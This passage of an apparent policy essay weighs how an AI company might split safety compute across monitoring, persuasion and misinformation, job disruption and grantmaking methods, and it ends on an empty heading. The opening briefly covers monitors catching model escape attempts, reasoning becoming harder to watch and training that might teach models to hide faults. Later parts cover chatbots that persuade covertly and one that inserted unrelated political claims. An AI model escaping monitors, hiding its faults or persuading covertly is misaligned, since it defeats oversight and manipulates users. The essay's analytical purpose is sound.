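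Models can also do more without writing their reasoning down. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best model managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) therefore treats oversight as increasingly important, because "alignment is not solved". Monitors still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. But if monitoring actions and written reasoning catches less than it used to, companies will need monitors that examine models' internal activity or review more cases in depth, which may use more compute.

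### The likely return on more compute

The return on additional compute varies widely across this work. More training of the kind in *Teaching Claude Why* would use so little of the budget that a company should do it anyway. Monitoring internal agents has a more predictable return and has to grow with their use. Realistic tests and searches of real transcripts look like the best use of extra compute now, because they show whether the other methods are working. Running large numbers of research agents could have by far the highest return or almost none.

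The possible benefit of this compute is larger than the possible harm, so the average return can be well above the most likely one. Agents might solve problems that people could not have solved in time. The compute could also achieve nothing, or do some harm by teaching models to hide their faults or by making them more capable. The return will probably rise as agents improve, but only where researchers can recognise good work.

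An invented example shows why a company should test automated research before committing its budget. Suppose a large programme of this research has a 20 percent chance of preventing 100 units of harm and otherwise prevents none. The same compute would reliably prevent 30 units elsewhere. The programme prevents 20 units on average, so the company should reject it. But suppose a pilot using a tenth of the compute would show whether the programme worked. The company could then put the rest into whichever option was better, and would prevent about 40 units on average.

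The pilot is worth running only if the company can trust its result. If half of all failed pilots looked like successes, the company would prevent about 29 units on average, slightly less than without the pilot. In the weak-to-strong experiment, the 97 percent success on small models disappeared in production. Anthropic discovered the failure because it had a harder test to try next.

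## What compute buys against economic disruption and misinformation

AI companies have less control over misinformation and economic disruption than over the behaviour of their own models. False content spreads through social networks and television, and other firms decide whom to hire. An AI company can still study both risks and change its own products, but most of this work needs little compute.

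### How persuasive chatbots can be

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, then discussed it for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds. They then rated the statement again, and the researchers compared their answers with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

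On average, the chatbots moved opinion by about 9 points. In a follow-up on GPT-4o, roughly 40 percent of the effect remained a month later. The table shows how much several changes added to a chatbot's persuasiveness.

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much compute in initial training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (open models) | 2.3 |
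| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in the training OpenAI gave them after pretraining. That difference mattered more than even a hundredfold increase in compute would be expected to. Choosing among a dozen or more possible replies raised the persuasive effect of a small open model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, which made it as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Someone with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a leading company's model, and that company's safeguards would not stop them.

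The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims that the chatbots made, and rated 81 percent of them accurate. The most persuasive chatbots tended to be less accurate. When it was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

False claims don't seem to persuade people more than true ones. Chatbots were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, true or false, and telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. So a company might be able to make its chatbot more truthful without making it less persuasive. That would reduce false content but not the manipulation of opinion, which is the other part of this risk.

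Conversations with AI can affect political behaviour as well as stated beliefs. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behaviour.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

Participants in most of these experiments are paid to discuss politics with a chatbot, which few people do by choice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot service, gave US voters four weeks to get used to it, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

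For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that looked for natural opportunities to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

If the answers had been votes on a basic income, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion would have shifted it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero. On a more sensitive measure of opinion, hidden persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation.

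One reason is that the chatbot had few opportunities. It raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the service to create more openings. Low exposure explains only part of the difference, because people who did encounter the arguments still changed their views only about a fifth as much as those who had the open conversation, perhaps because a passing mention is weaker than a sustained argument. Some users also noticed, and they rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

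The third of users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views did not change more. Velez and colleagues add that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and that such people's views tend to be hardest to change. They cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, in which about 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting and 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation.

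A company should therefore multiply persuasiveness by exposure when it estimates this harm. Suppose 10 million voters use a chatbot, 1 percent of them have a long conversation in which it openly argues for one side, and the result among those people shifts by 21 points. That is 21,000 votes, or about 0.2 percent of the total. A shift that small would make no difference in most elections but could decide a close one.

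The effect could be smaller outside the experiment, because basic income was an unusually easy subject to raise and to change minds about, and the researchers paid people to use the service. It could also be larger, because they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company that retrained its model to persuade might do better. The experiment provides no direct evidence about fake videos or false stories on social media.

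### The 2026 midterm elections

By October 2026, ahead of November's US midterm elections, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 AI-generated political advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 worth in the 2024 election cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project thinks the 2026 figure is too low because AI is hard to detect. Many of the advertisements did not disclose that AI had made them.

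These figures measure what campaigns spent, not how many votes they changed. Not every AI-generated advertisement is deceptive. One showed a Republican candidate embracing Hillary Clinton, which many viewers would have recognised as mockery. Another showed a Democratic candidate laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11", which could do more damage if viewers took it for real footage. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts also worry voters will start to doubt genuine recordings. A count of people who believed a fake wouldn't include that harm.

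Foreign governments used AI as well. In October, OpenAI said it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to write almost 100 fabricated news stories under the names of seven invented reporters. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes this case and tests of popular chatbots by the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute. The chatbots consistently disputed false claims about elections, such as stories of rigged voting machines, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, sometimes even material they had made themselves.

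This evidence supports a modest estimate of the harm so far, though the effects on close elections and on trust in genuine news are very uncertain. It doesn't show that the risk is negligible, and campaigns clearly think the advertisements are worth paying for.

### What compute can do about misinformation

Training a model to be more accurate can take very little compute. Hackenburg and colleagues trained two open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This raised the share of accurate claims by almost 5 percentage points, though it didn't make the models noticeably more persuasive. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, one pass over these conversations would take about 30 GPU-hours for the larger model, which has 405 billion parameters, if each conversation averaged 2,000 tokens.

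A bigger model isn't necessarily more truthful. In the same research, the large GPT-4.5 made inaccurate claims more often than GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier. Training examples and goals seem to matter more than compute.

Measuring persuasion mainly requires people, not compute. The about 91,000 persuasive conversations in the three experiments took about 13,700 hours of participants' time, which would cost about $164,000 at an assumed rate of $12 an hour. If each conversation used 10,000 tokens at $10 per million, running the chatbots would cost about $9,000. OpenAI could easily afford such tests, although persuasion is no longer in its safety framework. Companies also need field studies, which take months, because a short test can't measure how often persuasive conversations happen in ordinary use.

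Checking chatbots for hidden political bias takes few people. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's replies, so outsiders can detect it by regularly sending the same questions and looking for changes in the replies. Sending 10,000 questions a day, at 1,000 tokens per question and reply combined, would cost about $36,500 a year at $10 per million tokens.

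A company can also mark the images, audio and video that its models produce, for instance with a hidden pattern that software can detect. Adding the mark should take little compute compared with generating the content. But it helps only if platforms check for it and tell their users, and people can avoid it by using a generator that doesn't add one. The mark also identifies only where content came from, so users can't tell from it whether an advertisement is misleading or whether a real photograph was taken in a different war from the one claimed.

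AI can correct false beliefs as well as spread them. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than their own open conversation about basic income had. A million such conversations would cost about $100,000 at the token prices above, but it would be difficult to get people to have them. Someone who is sure that an election was stolen may never ask a chatbot about it, just as most users in the field experiment rarely gave the chatbot an opening to mention basic income.

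Finding organised campaigns takes some compute, because an AI company has to search its traffic for groups of accounts that behave alike, but it also takes information from outside the company. The company may see someone writing news stories with its chatbot, while a social network can see which fake accounts share them, and a government may know who is paying. More compute wouldn't restore cooperation between the US government and its state and industry partners, which was weakening before the midterms, according to *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

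As a safeguard, a company could have a second model check factual claims against reliable sources before the user sees them. Checking a reply might take as much compute as writing it, in which case checking every conversation would double the compute needed to serve customers. In the Anthropic analysis that Velez and colleagues cite, about 5.75 percent of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Checking only these would add about 5.75 percent to that compute, if they are of average length.

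In Larsen and Dean's first invented set of accounts, serving customers takes 19 percent of all compute, so the checks would take about 1.1 percent, or 7 percent of a safety budget equal to 15 percent of the company's compute. The benefit is uncertain because chatbots already reject many common falsehoods and the checker would also make mistakes. Customers want accurate answers, so the company has a commercial reason to run such checks with compute from its product budget.

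### The labour market in late 2026

AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States. The unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to the trade publication HRD America. But employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

The clearest sign of harm is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen analysed payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month up to June 2026, and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19 percent lower than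 if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The gap for young workers was 15 percent a year earlier. It comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. Employment declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly assists workers.

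AI may not be the whole explanation. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, while other critics pointed to overhiring by technology companies and distortions from the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap persists when they leave out technology firms and allow for interest rates and remote work. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Some of the differences between occupations also began before ChatGPT. They don't claim to have measured the effect of AI. Their evidence justifies close monitoring, but not treating all 19 percent as damage from AI.

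Layoff counts are a poor measure of economic disruption from AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. A separate Goldman estimate in June put the net loss in the industries AI affects at about 11,000 jobs a month. Employers also choose which reasons to give for layoffs. According to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 planned cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October.

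AI is creating jobs too. Lichtenberg reports Goldman's estimate that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above trend. Much of this work ends when the building is finished, and a laid-off graphic designer can't easily become an electrician. The totals may also understate how long older workers suffer after losing their jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that those aged 35 and over are the worst affected.

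Evidence from employers also points to reduced hiring. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been filling a smaller share of its technical openings with junior staff. Neither the 58 companies nor Anthropic are typical of the economy, but other employers may later do what heavy users of AI are doing now.

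### What company research on jobs needs

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks which kinds of work people do with Claude. It uses a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers set questions about each one, such as what task the user is working on. The tool groups similar answers and discards any group with too few users, so researchers see totals and descriptions instead of the conversations.

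This analysis is cheap. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports a cost of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. At that price, analysing a million conversations every day would cost about $178,000 a year. Long sessions with AI agents would cost more than the short chats of 2024, but a company could analyse a random sample instead of every conversation. If a type of work makes up 1 percent of conversations, an estimate from a sample of 250,000 would usually fall between 0.96 and 1.04 percent.

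The Index has become more detailed. Anthropic (2026) now samples conversations continuously instead of for one week at a time, and has linked about 9,700 people's usage to their survey answers. More than a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year, and those early in their careers were the most worried about losing their jobs. The respondents were regular Claude users, about 30 percent of them in computing or mathematical occupations, so they aren't representative of all workers.

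OpenAI instead tests what models can do before employers adopt them widely. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 test tasks across 44 occupations. Each task takes an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of these tasks, other experts compared the models' work with a professional's without being told which was which. In 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6 percent of the time.

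Almost all the cost of this evaluation is expert time. Each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model. The graders took more than an hour per comparison, but even at one hour each and an assumed wage of $60 an hour, grading one model would cost about $119,000. Compute for the model's 660 attempts would cost $3,300, assuming $5 per attempt.

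Compute can replace some of this expert time. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader that agreed with experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71 percent of the time. A company could use such a grader to test every new model and have people check only a sample. But a model's good score doesn't show that a job will disappear, because the tasks came with complete instructions and didn't involve talking to colleagues or clients. Working out what a client wants can be a large part of a job.

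### Money and legislation

Research can identify who is losing work, but compute can't pay for unemployment benefits, retraining or wage insurance, which replaces part of a worker's lost income when they have to take a lower-paid job.

The payments would cost far more than a safety compute budget could cover. Paying $10,000 to each of the 208,000 people in Goldman's count would cost about $2.1 billion. One percent of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026, or $500 million, would give each person about $2,400 if OpenAI could turn it all into cash. Governments can raise much more through taxes and can keep paying for years.

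Legislation matters even more in the worst cases. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the US economy in 2030 under different assumptions about AI. In scenarios where AI raises growth to at most about twice the normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range. If growth is faster than ever before, knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer, although society as a whole becomes far richer. There would then be enough money to compensate people, but legislators would have to decide to share it.

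A company could help a little by donating compute, for example to give displaced workers free AI tutoring or help with job applications. This would be most useful where workers lack the skills to fill vacancies. It would do much less for a 23-year-old with a computing degree if employers have stopped hiring beginners.

A company might reduce the harm more through decisions about its products. It could design them to assist workers instead of replacing them, or tell customers about new abilities early enough for them to retrain staff. These choices may cost the company revenue but need hardly any safety compute. However, customers may still use products designed to assist workers to automate the work.

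### The case for early warning

AI companies can see what people use AI for, while governments and universities can't. A payroll record shows that a firm has stopped hiring translators, but not whether AI now does their work. Usage data could show the change first, perhaps while there is still time to extend unemployment benefits or redirect training courses. Anthropic (2026) says one purpose of its Economic Index is to help researchers and policymakers prepare for such changes.

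Outside researchers already depend on such data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Economic Index to separate occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks from those where they use it for assistance. Without it, their evidence linking AI to the decline in young workers' employment would have been much weaker.

Anthropic acknowledges that a handful of AI companies hold most of the data on real-world use, and that they often publish research on their own questions. In 2026 it let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, design their own studies, and gave each one results from about 250,000 conversations. At Clio's 2024 price, analysing all three samples would cost less than $400.

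The pilot was nonetheless slow and took a lot of work. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the partnerships started in February and that the outside groups then helped refine their questions over several rounds. Lawyers and privacy staff reviewed the plans, and other staff read every group description before sharing it. Anthropic published an account of the pilot in August. The pilot mainly required staff time and care in protecting users' privacy.

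Extra compute could improve the results by letting researchers ask Claude a question in ten wordings on the same sample and see whether the answers agree. Claude's answers depend on a question's wording, and Anthropic removed one set of Oxford's results because it suspected that a badly phrased question had made them misleading. Trying ten wordings on 250,000 conversations would cost about $1,200.

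More compute would not fill the largest gap in the data. The pilot left out business customers and software developers who connect their own programs to Claude. These customers are the most likely to automate a whole job, so a warning system that excludes them could miss the change it is meant to detect. Including them would mean negotiating contracts and protecting trade secrets. CDT, a US digital rights group, suggests that lawmakers could help by allowing companies to test privacy-preserving ways to share usage data (CDT, 2024).

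Usage data also can't show what happens to workers. A translator whose firm starts using Claude might lose her job, take on more clients or move to checking the translations. To find out, researchers would need to compare usage with payroll records by occupation and region. Part of this already exists. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a public dashboard that will update their payroll results every month.

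An invented example shows why this is still one of the best uses of a small amount of compute. Suppose a government could save 50,000 workers $5,000 each by acting on an earlier warning, and there is a 10 percent chance that it would act. The expected benefit is $25 million, about 140 times the $178,000 cost of analysing a million conversations a day for a year. Analysing two million a day would hardly make the warning any earlier, so the company would do more good by hiring people to share the data safely and explain it to officials.

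### How much compute to set aside

Compute for persuasion tests, daily bias checks, usage analysis and grading one model's work would cost an estimated total of about $227,000, less than 0.05 percent of a $500 million safety compute budget. Even if the estimates are fifty times too low, the total is about 2.3 percent of the budget.

For both risks, the marginal return on compute is probably high at first and falls quickly once the company has funded a few good projects. The company should fund those projects in full, along with the staff they need, instead of starting with a fixed percentage for each risk.

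Two developments could raise the amount. Live fact-checking would need compute that grows with traffic, so a company that wanted it but couldn't cover it from the product budget might give misinformation several percent of its safety compute. AI agents might also take over much of the economists' work, such as building models of local job markets for every region and occupation. That would be worth the compute if officials used the results, and a company could test whether they do by starting with one region.

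## How grantmakers divide money between unlike causes

Foundations have spent more than a decade dividing money among causes as different as malaria, factory farming and AI. Some convert every benefit into one unit and fund whatever scores highest. Others don't trust such conversions, so they give each set of values its own budget. A company dividing compute among four unlike risks can borrow from both approaches, though parts of each depend on conditions that don't hold for a company.

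### Funding bars

GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends global health programmes, compares grants with giving cash to people who live on about $2.15 a day. A programme scores 10x if it does ten times as much good as cash for the same money (GiveWell, 2026). GiveWell then projects how much money it will have and sets a minimum score, called its funding bar, at the level where it expects to fund every opportunity above it.

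The bar is an estimate of λ, the value of the last unit spent, and it can be far below the average value per unit. In 2025 the bar was 8x, but GiveWell estimates its grants averaged about 16x. In 2026 GiveWell expected to have more money and lowered the bar to 6x, which it thinks may allow about $90 million in extra grants this year.

Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, scores a grant 1x if each dollar does as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Until July 2026, its minimum score for global health and wellbeing grants was about 2,000x, equivalent to saving a year of healthy life for $50.

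Coefficient Giving needed an exchange rate to compare its bar with GiveWell's. In 2025 the two organisations assessed samples of each other's grants, as they had in 2022. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that they mostly agreed about GiveWell's grants, which Coefficient Giving rated 1.11 times as highly as GiveWell did. But Coefficient Giving rated its own grants, many of which pay for policy work and research with uncertain prospects, roughly three times as highly as GiveWell did.

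Coefficient Giving gave equal weight to both teams and raised its conversion factor from 1.18 to 1.6, which made GiveWell's programmes look 36 percent better. It also raised its estimate of health's share of the benefits of GiveWell's grants from 50 to 77 percent. Because it values health 25 percent more highly relative to income than GiveWell does, this added another 6 percent, for a total of 44 percent.

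Both organisations measured the health and income of living people, and had years of trial evidence for many programmes. Their exchange rate can still change by 44 percent, so a company should expect much larger errors when it compares a deceived voter with a lost job. GiveWell gives these comparisons less weight than Coefficient Giving does, because estimates for speculative work depend on assumptions that are very hard to check.

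The exchange rate still guides a lot of money. Coefficient Giving chose GiveWell mainly to bring their two funding bars closer together, according to *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). Coefficient Giving halved its bar to 1,000x, or about 4.5x in GiveWell's units. GiveWell's bar is 6x, so a dollar moved from Coefficient Giving's weakest grants to GiveWell's weakest would do about a third more good.

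The allocation rose almost sixfold while the bar only halved. One reason is that Coefficient Giving thinks returns fall more slowly at GiveWell than in its own portfolio. Halving the bar doubles the amount worth spending if the marginal return is inversely proportional to spending, but quadruples it if the return is inversely proportional to the square root of spending. Coefficient Giving also wanted to help charities grow before other donors arrive, and it describes the increase as a one-off surge.

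A company could set a funding bar for compute in much the same way. Suppose four projects each need a million GPU-hours and would prevent 12, 8, 6 and 4 units of harm. With 3 million hours available, the company funds the first three, and the bar lies between 4 and 6. If it gets another million hours, it can also fund the fourth. This works well when the projects address the same kind of harm, because the company then doesn't need an exchange rate to compare their scores.

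### Cross-cause models

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tried to put causes as different as global health, animal welfare and reducing existential risks on one scale. Its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, released in 2023, compares them by the healthy years of life gained per $1,000.

A user chooses a range for each uncertain input instead of a single number. For a project against an existential risk, the inputs include the chance that it has any effect, how much it changes the risk, whether it might backfire and how far into the future the benefits count. The model then draws a value from each range, calculates the result and repeats the process many times. The output shows the average and the spread of possible results.

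For existential risks, the average can be misleading on its own. A project may achieve nothing in the great majority of runs and still have a high average because of a few enormous successes. The average also depends on moral assumptions. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, with 40 years left on average, extinction loses 320 billion years of life. Including a thousand later generations of 8 billion people, each living 80 years, adds 640 trillion years, or 2,000 times as much.

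No experiment or forecast can settle which of these people is right, but a company can use such a model to learn which disagreements affect its funding decisions. If a project qualifies for funding whether or not future generations count, the company can fund it without settling that disagreement. If a project qualifies only when future generations count, more research on its chances of success may not help much, because the decision depends on a value judgement.

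### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly advises the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on donations, uses several people's judgements without requiring them to agree. Its method is called the "S-Process", short for "Simulation Process".

Each recommender studies the applicants and draws a curve for each, showing the value of the next dollar at every level of funding. In a 2021 round, recommenders set three numbers per curve: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bends in between. Recommenders then discuss their disagreements and revise their curves. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much money to entrust to each. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), an algorithm then lets the recommenders take turns, and on each turn gives money to the applicant for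 whom that recommender values the next dollar most. The funder can adjust the final amounts.

Suppose a company used this method to divide 6 million GPU-hours between a project that searches agents' transcripts for deception and one that repairs hospital software. The recommenders, an alignment researcher and a security engineer, control 3 million hours each.

The researcher values the first million hours of the search at 8 points and each further million at 2 points less than the one before. The engineer thinks the search is worthless. Both value the first million hours of repairs at 7 points and each further million at half a point less than the one before. The algorithm counts everything a project has already received, whoever gave it.

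| Turn | Recommender | Value of the next million hours on the search | Value of the next million hours on repairs | Project chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researcher | 8 | 7 | Search |
| 2 | Engineer | 0 | 7 | Repairs |
| 3 | Researcher | 6 | 6.5 | Repairs |
| 4 | Engineer | 0 | 6 | Repairs |
| 5 | Researcher | 6 | 5.5 | Search |
| 6 | Engineer | 0 | 5.5 | Repairs |

The search gets 2 million hours and the repairs get 4 million. If the company had averaged the two sets of curves, the search would have got nothing, because its first million hours would have scored 4 and even the sixth million on repairs would have scored 4.5.

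The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) accepts this difference on purpose. According to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the process generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone is excited about. This helps unusual ideas that most reviewers would reject, such as a new approach to detecting deception. But a recommender who spots a fatal flaw cannot veto the project. If the engineer is right, the company wastes a third of the compute. Since 2024 SFF has partly offset this problem with a simulated recommender that uses the average of everyone's curves, which directed about a tenth of the money in 2025.

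The algorithm is useful for compute partly because the company can rerun it whenever the total changes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) did this after its 2025 round to show other donors where more money would go. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists $90,000 for the forecasting platform Metaculus out of an extra $5 million, but only $10,000 more out of the following $10 million. METR would have received $220,000 and then another $990,000. A company that gets new chips every month could reuse last month's curves instead of debating the split again.

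The algorithm compares only the next unit, so it would never start funding an experiment that has a minimum useful size. The recommenders would have to enter such an experiment as a single block.

### The S-process in practice

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) plans a rough amount for each part of a funding round, but the final amounts can be very different. In 2025 it had a main group of recommenders and two smaller groups, one for fairness and one for freedom. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) compares the planned and final amounts.

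| Group of recommenders | Planned | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness | $2–4 million | $1.8 million |
| Simulated average | no separate estimate | $3.58 million |

A company that wants to protect a minimum for one of the four risks would therefore have to make that minimum binding. It could also decide, as SFF seems to have done, that the recommenders' evidence matters more than the original plan. But Tallinn could let the total grow to more than $34 million, while a company with a fixed safety budget would have to take any increase for one group from another.

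The 2026 round drew complaints from people who had worked on it. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by one of the recommenders, describes faulty software, too little training and a five-month wait between the application deadline and the decisions. For anyone copying the method, the most serious complaint is that some recommenders' curves did not match their opinions. One experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the recommender changed them after a colleague objected. Another participant replied that the original figures made more sense in context.

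The critic still thought SFF's grants probably achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. SFF's organisers replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of the roughly 200 proposals, and that a separate fast-track scheme had approved over $8 million in April and May.

*Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), by someone who has taken part in four SFF rounds, takes a more positive view overall but agrees that the process was breaking down under the number of applications. It also points to a problem that better software wouldn't fix, which is that recommenders have to express many conflicting considerations as the marginal value of a dollar. The S-process lets recommenders disagree about how to compare unlike causes, but each still has to compare them.

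*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) announced an open platform of the same name, based on the S-process. Evaluators list their priorities and can ignore subjects they know little about, while funders choose which evaluators to follow. When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If one would pay up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second pays the remaining $50,000. The first round was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million, and those grants have since been decided.

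This rule would help a company with work that addresses two risks. Suppose the misuse team has 30 million GPU-hours and the loss-of-control team has 60 million. Both want a tool for reading a model's internal activity. The misuse team supports using up to 9 million hours on it, and the loss-of-control team up to 12 million. The misuse team would contribute 3 million of the first 9 million hours and the loss-of-control team 6 million. The loss-of-control team would also contribute the remaining 3 million. The company would also have a record of how much of this shared work each team was willing to support.

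### Worldview diversification

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, argued that the foundation should put substantial resources behind every worldview it found highly plausible. A worldview is a set of moral and factual beliefs that together imply a ranking of causes. Under one worldview, only people might matter, while under another, farmed animals might matter a great deal, and under a third, the long-term future might matter most.

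The funder first decides which worldviews are plausible enough to count, then gives each a share of the budget. Staff spend each share on whatever does the most good according to that worldview, measured in its own unit. They can set a minimum standard for grants within each share without converting an animal's suffering into a change in the chance of extinction. The funder reviews the shares from time to time.

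Karnofsky gives diminishing returns as one reason for giving each worldview a separate budget. If a single worldview receives all the money, its last grants are much less useful than its first, and the same money might pay for outstanding opportunities elsewhere. But a funder that measured every cause on a common scale would also spread its money for this reason. Diminishing returns therefore justify separate budgets only if the funder distrusts the scale.

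There is often good reason to distrust averaging across worldviews. Suppose a company gives a 10 percent chance to a worldview on which research on loss of control has a weight of 1,000, and a 90 percent chance to one on which that research has no value and other work has a weight of 1. The average weights are 100 for research on loss of control and 0.9 for other work. With logarithmic returns and no existing effort, the company would put 99 percent of its compute into research that it thinks is probably worthless. If it instead divided its compute in proportion to its confidence in each worldview, that research would get no more than 10 percent.

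If the figure of 1,000 is right, the company gives up most of the expected benefit in return for this protection when it follows the shares. The case for following the shares is strongest when such a figure is little more than a guess, because a guess ten times as high or as low would barely change a share based on confidence.

Karnofsky also argues that separate budgets are fair, because people with these worldviews might all agree to share if they didn't yet know which worldview would control the most money or find the best opportunities. Separate budgets also let a foundation build expertise in several fields, so it can act quickly if it changes its mind.

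The two Coefficient Giving leaders who wrote its 2025 and 2026 announcements disagree about how much worldview diversification matters. One sees supporting GiveWell's safer grants alongside the foundation's riskier work as a modest form of it. The other thinks the comparison of returns already includes the benefits. Both supported the same allocations, so they didn't have to resolve the disagreement.

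A company using worldview diversification should divide its compute among worldviews rather than risks. Giving each of the four risks a quarter doesn't do this, because someone who cares mainly about people alive today might want to fund work on all four. Equal shares per risk also depend on how the company lists the risks. If it split misuse into cyberattacks and weapons, each of the five risks would get a fifth, and misuse would go from 25 to 40 percent of the compute without any new evidence.

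Dividing the budget by worldview has the same problem in a milder form, because two versions of concern for the long-term future could count as one worldview or two. Basing shares on confidence avoids the double counting, since splitting a worldview also splits the confidence in it, but the company then needs defensible probabilities for moral views. Karnofsky offered no formula for these, so the company would have no clear basis for choosing a share of 30 percent over one of 40.

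### Missed trades

Separate budgets can also leave every worldview worse off than necessary. Suppose two teams, representing different worldviews, each have 10 million GPU-hours left. Each team has a favourite project that it values at 10 points and the other values at zero. Either could instead put its hours into better monitoring, which both value at 8 points per 10 million hours.

Acting alone, each team chooses its favourite project and scores 10. If both put their hours into monitoring, each scores 16. Neither will switch without an agreement, because a team that switches alone gets 8 from its own hours instead of 10.

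Teams can also trade compute over time. Suppose the first team's last million GPU-hours are worth 10 points by its own measure this year but will be worth 5 next year, while the second team's are worth 1 point in both years. If the second team lends the first a million hours now in return for 1.5 million next year, the first gains 10 points and gives up about 7.5, while the second loses 1 and gains about 1.5.

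Without the loan, the company's decisions imply that a point for the second team is worth 10 points for the first team this year and 5 next year, although nobody's values have changed. The implied exchange rate changes because the shares stay fixed while the available projects vary. A company should let its teams lend and trade compute, starting from their fixed shares.

### Moral parliaments and bargaining

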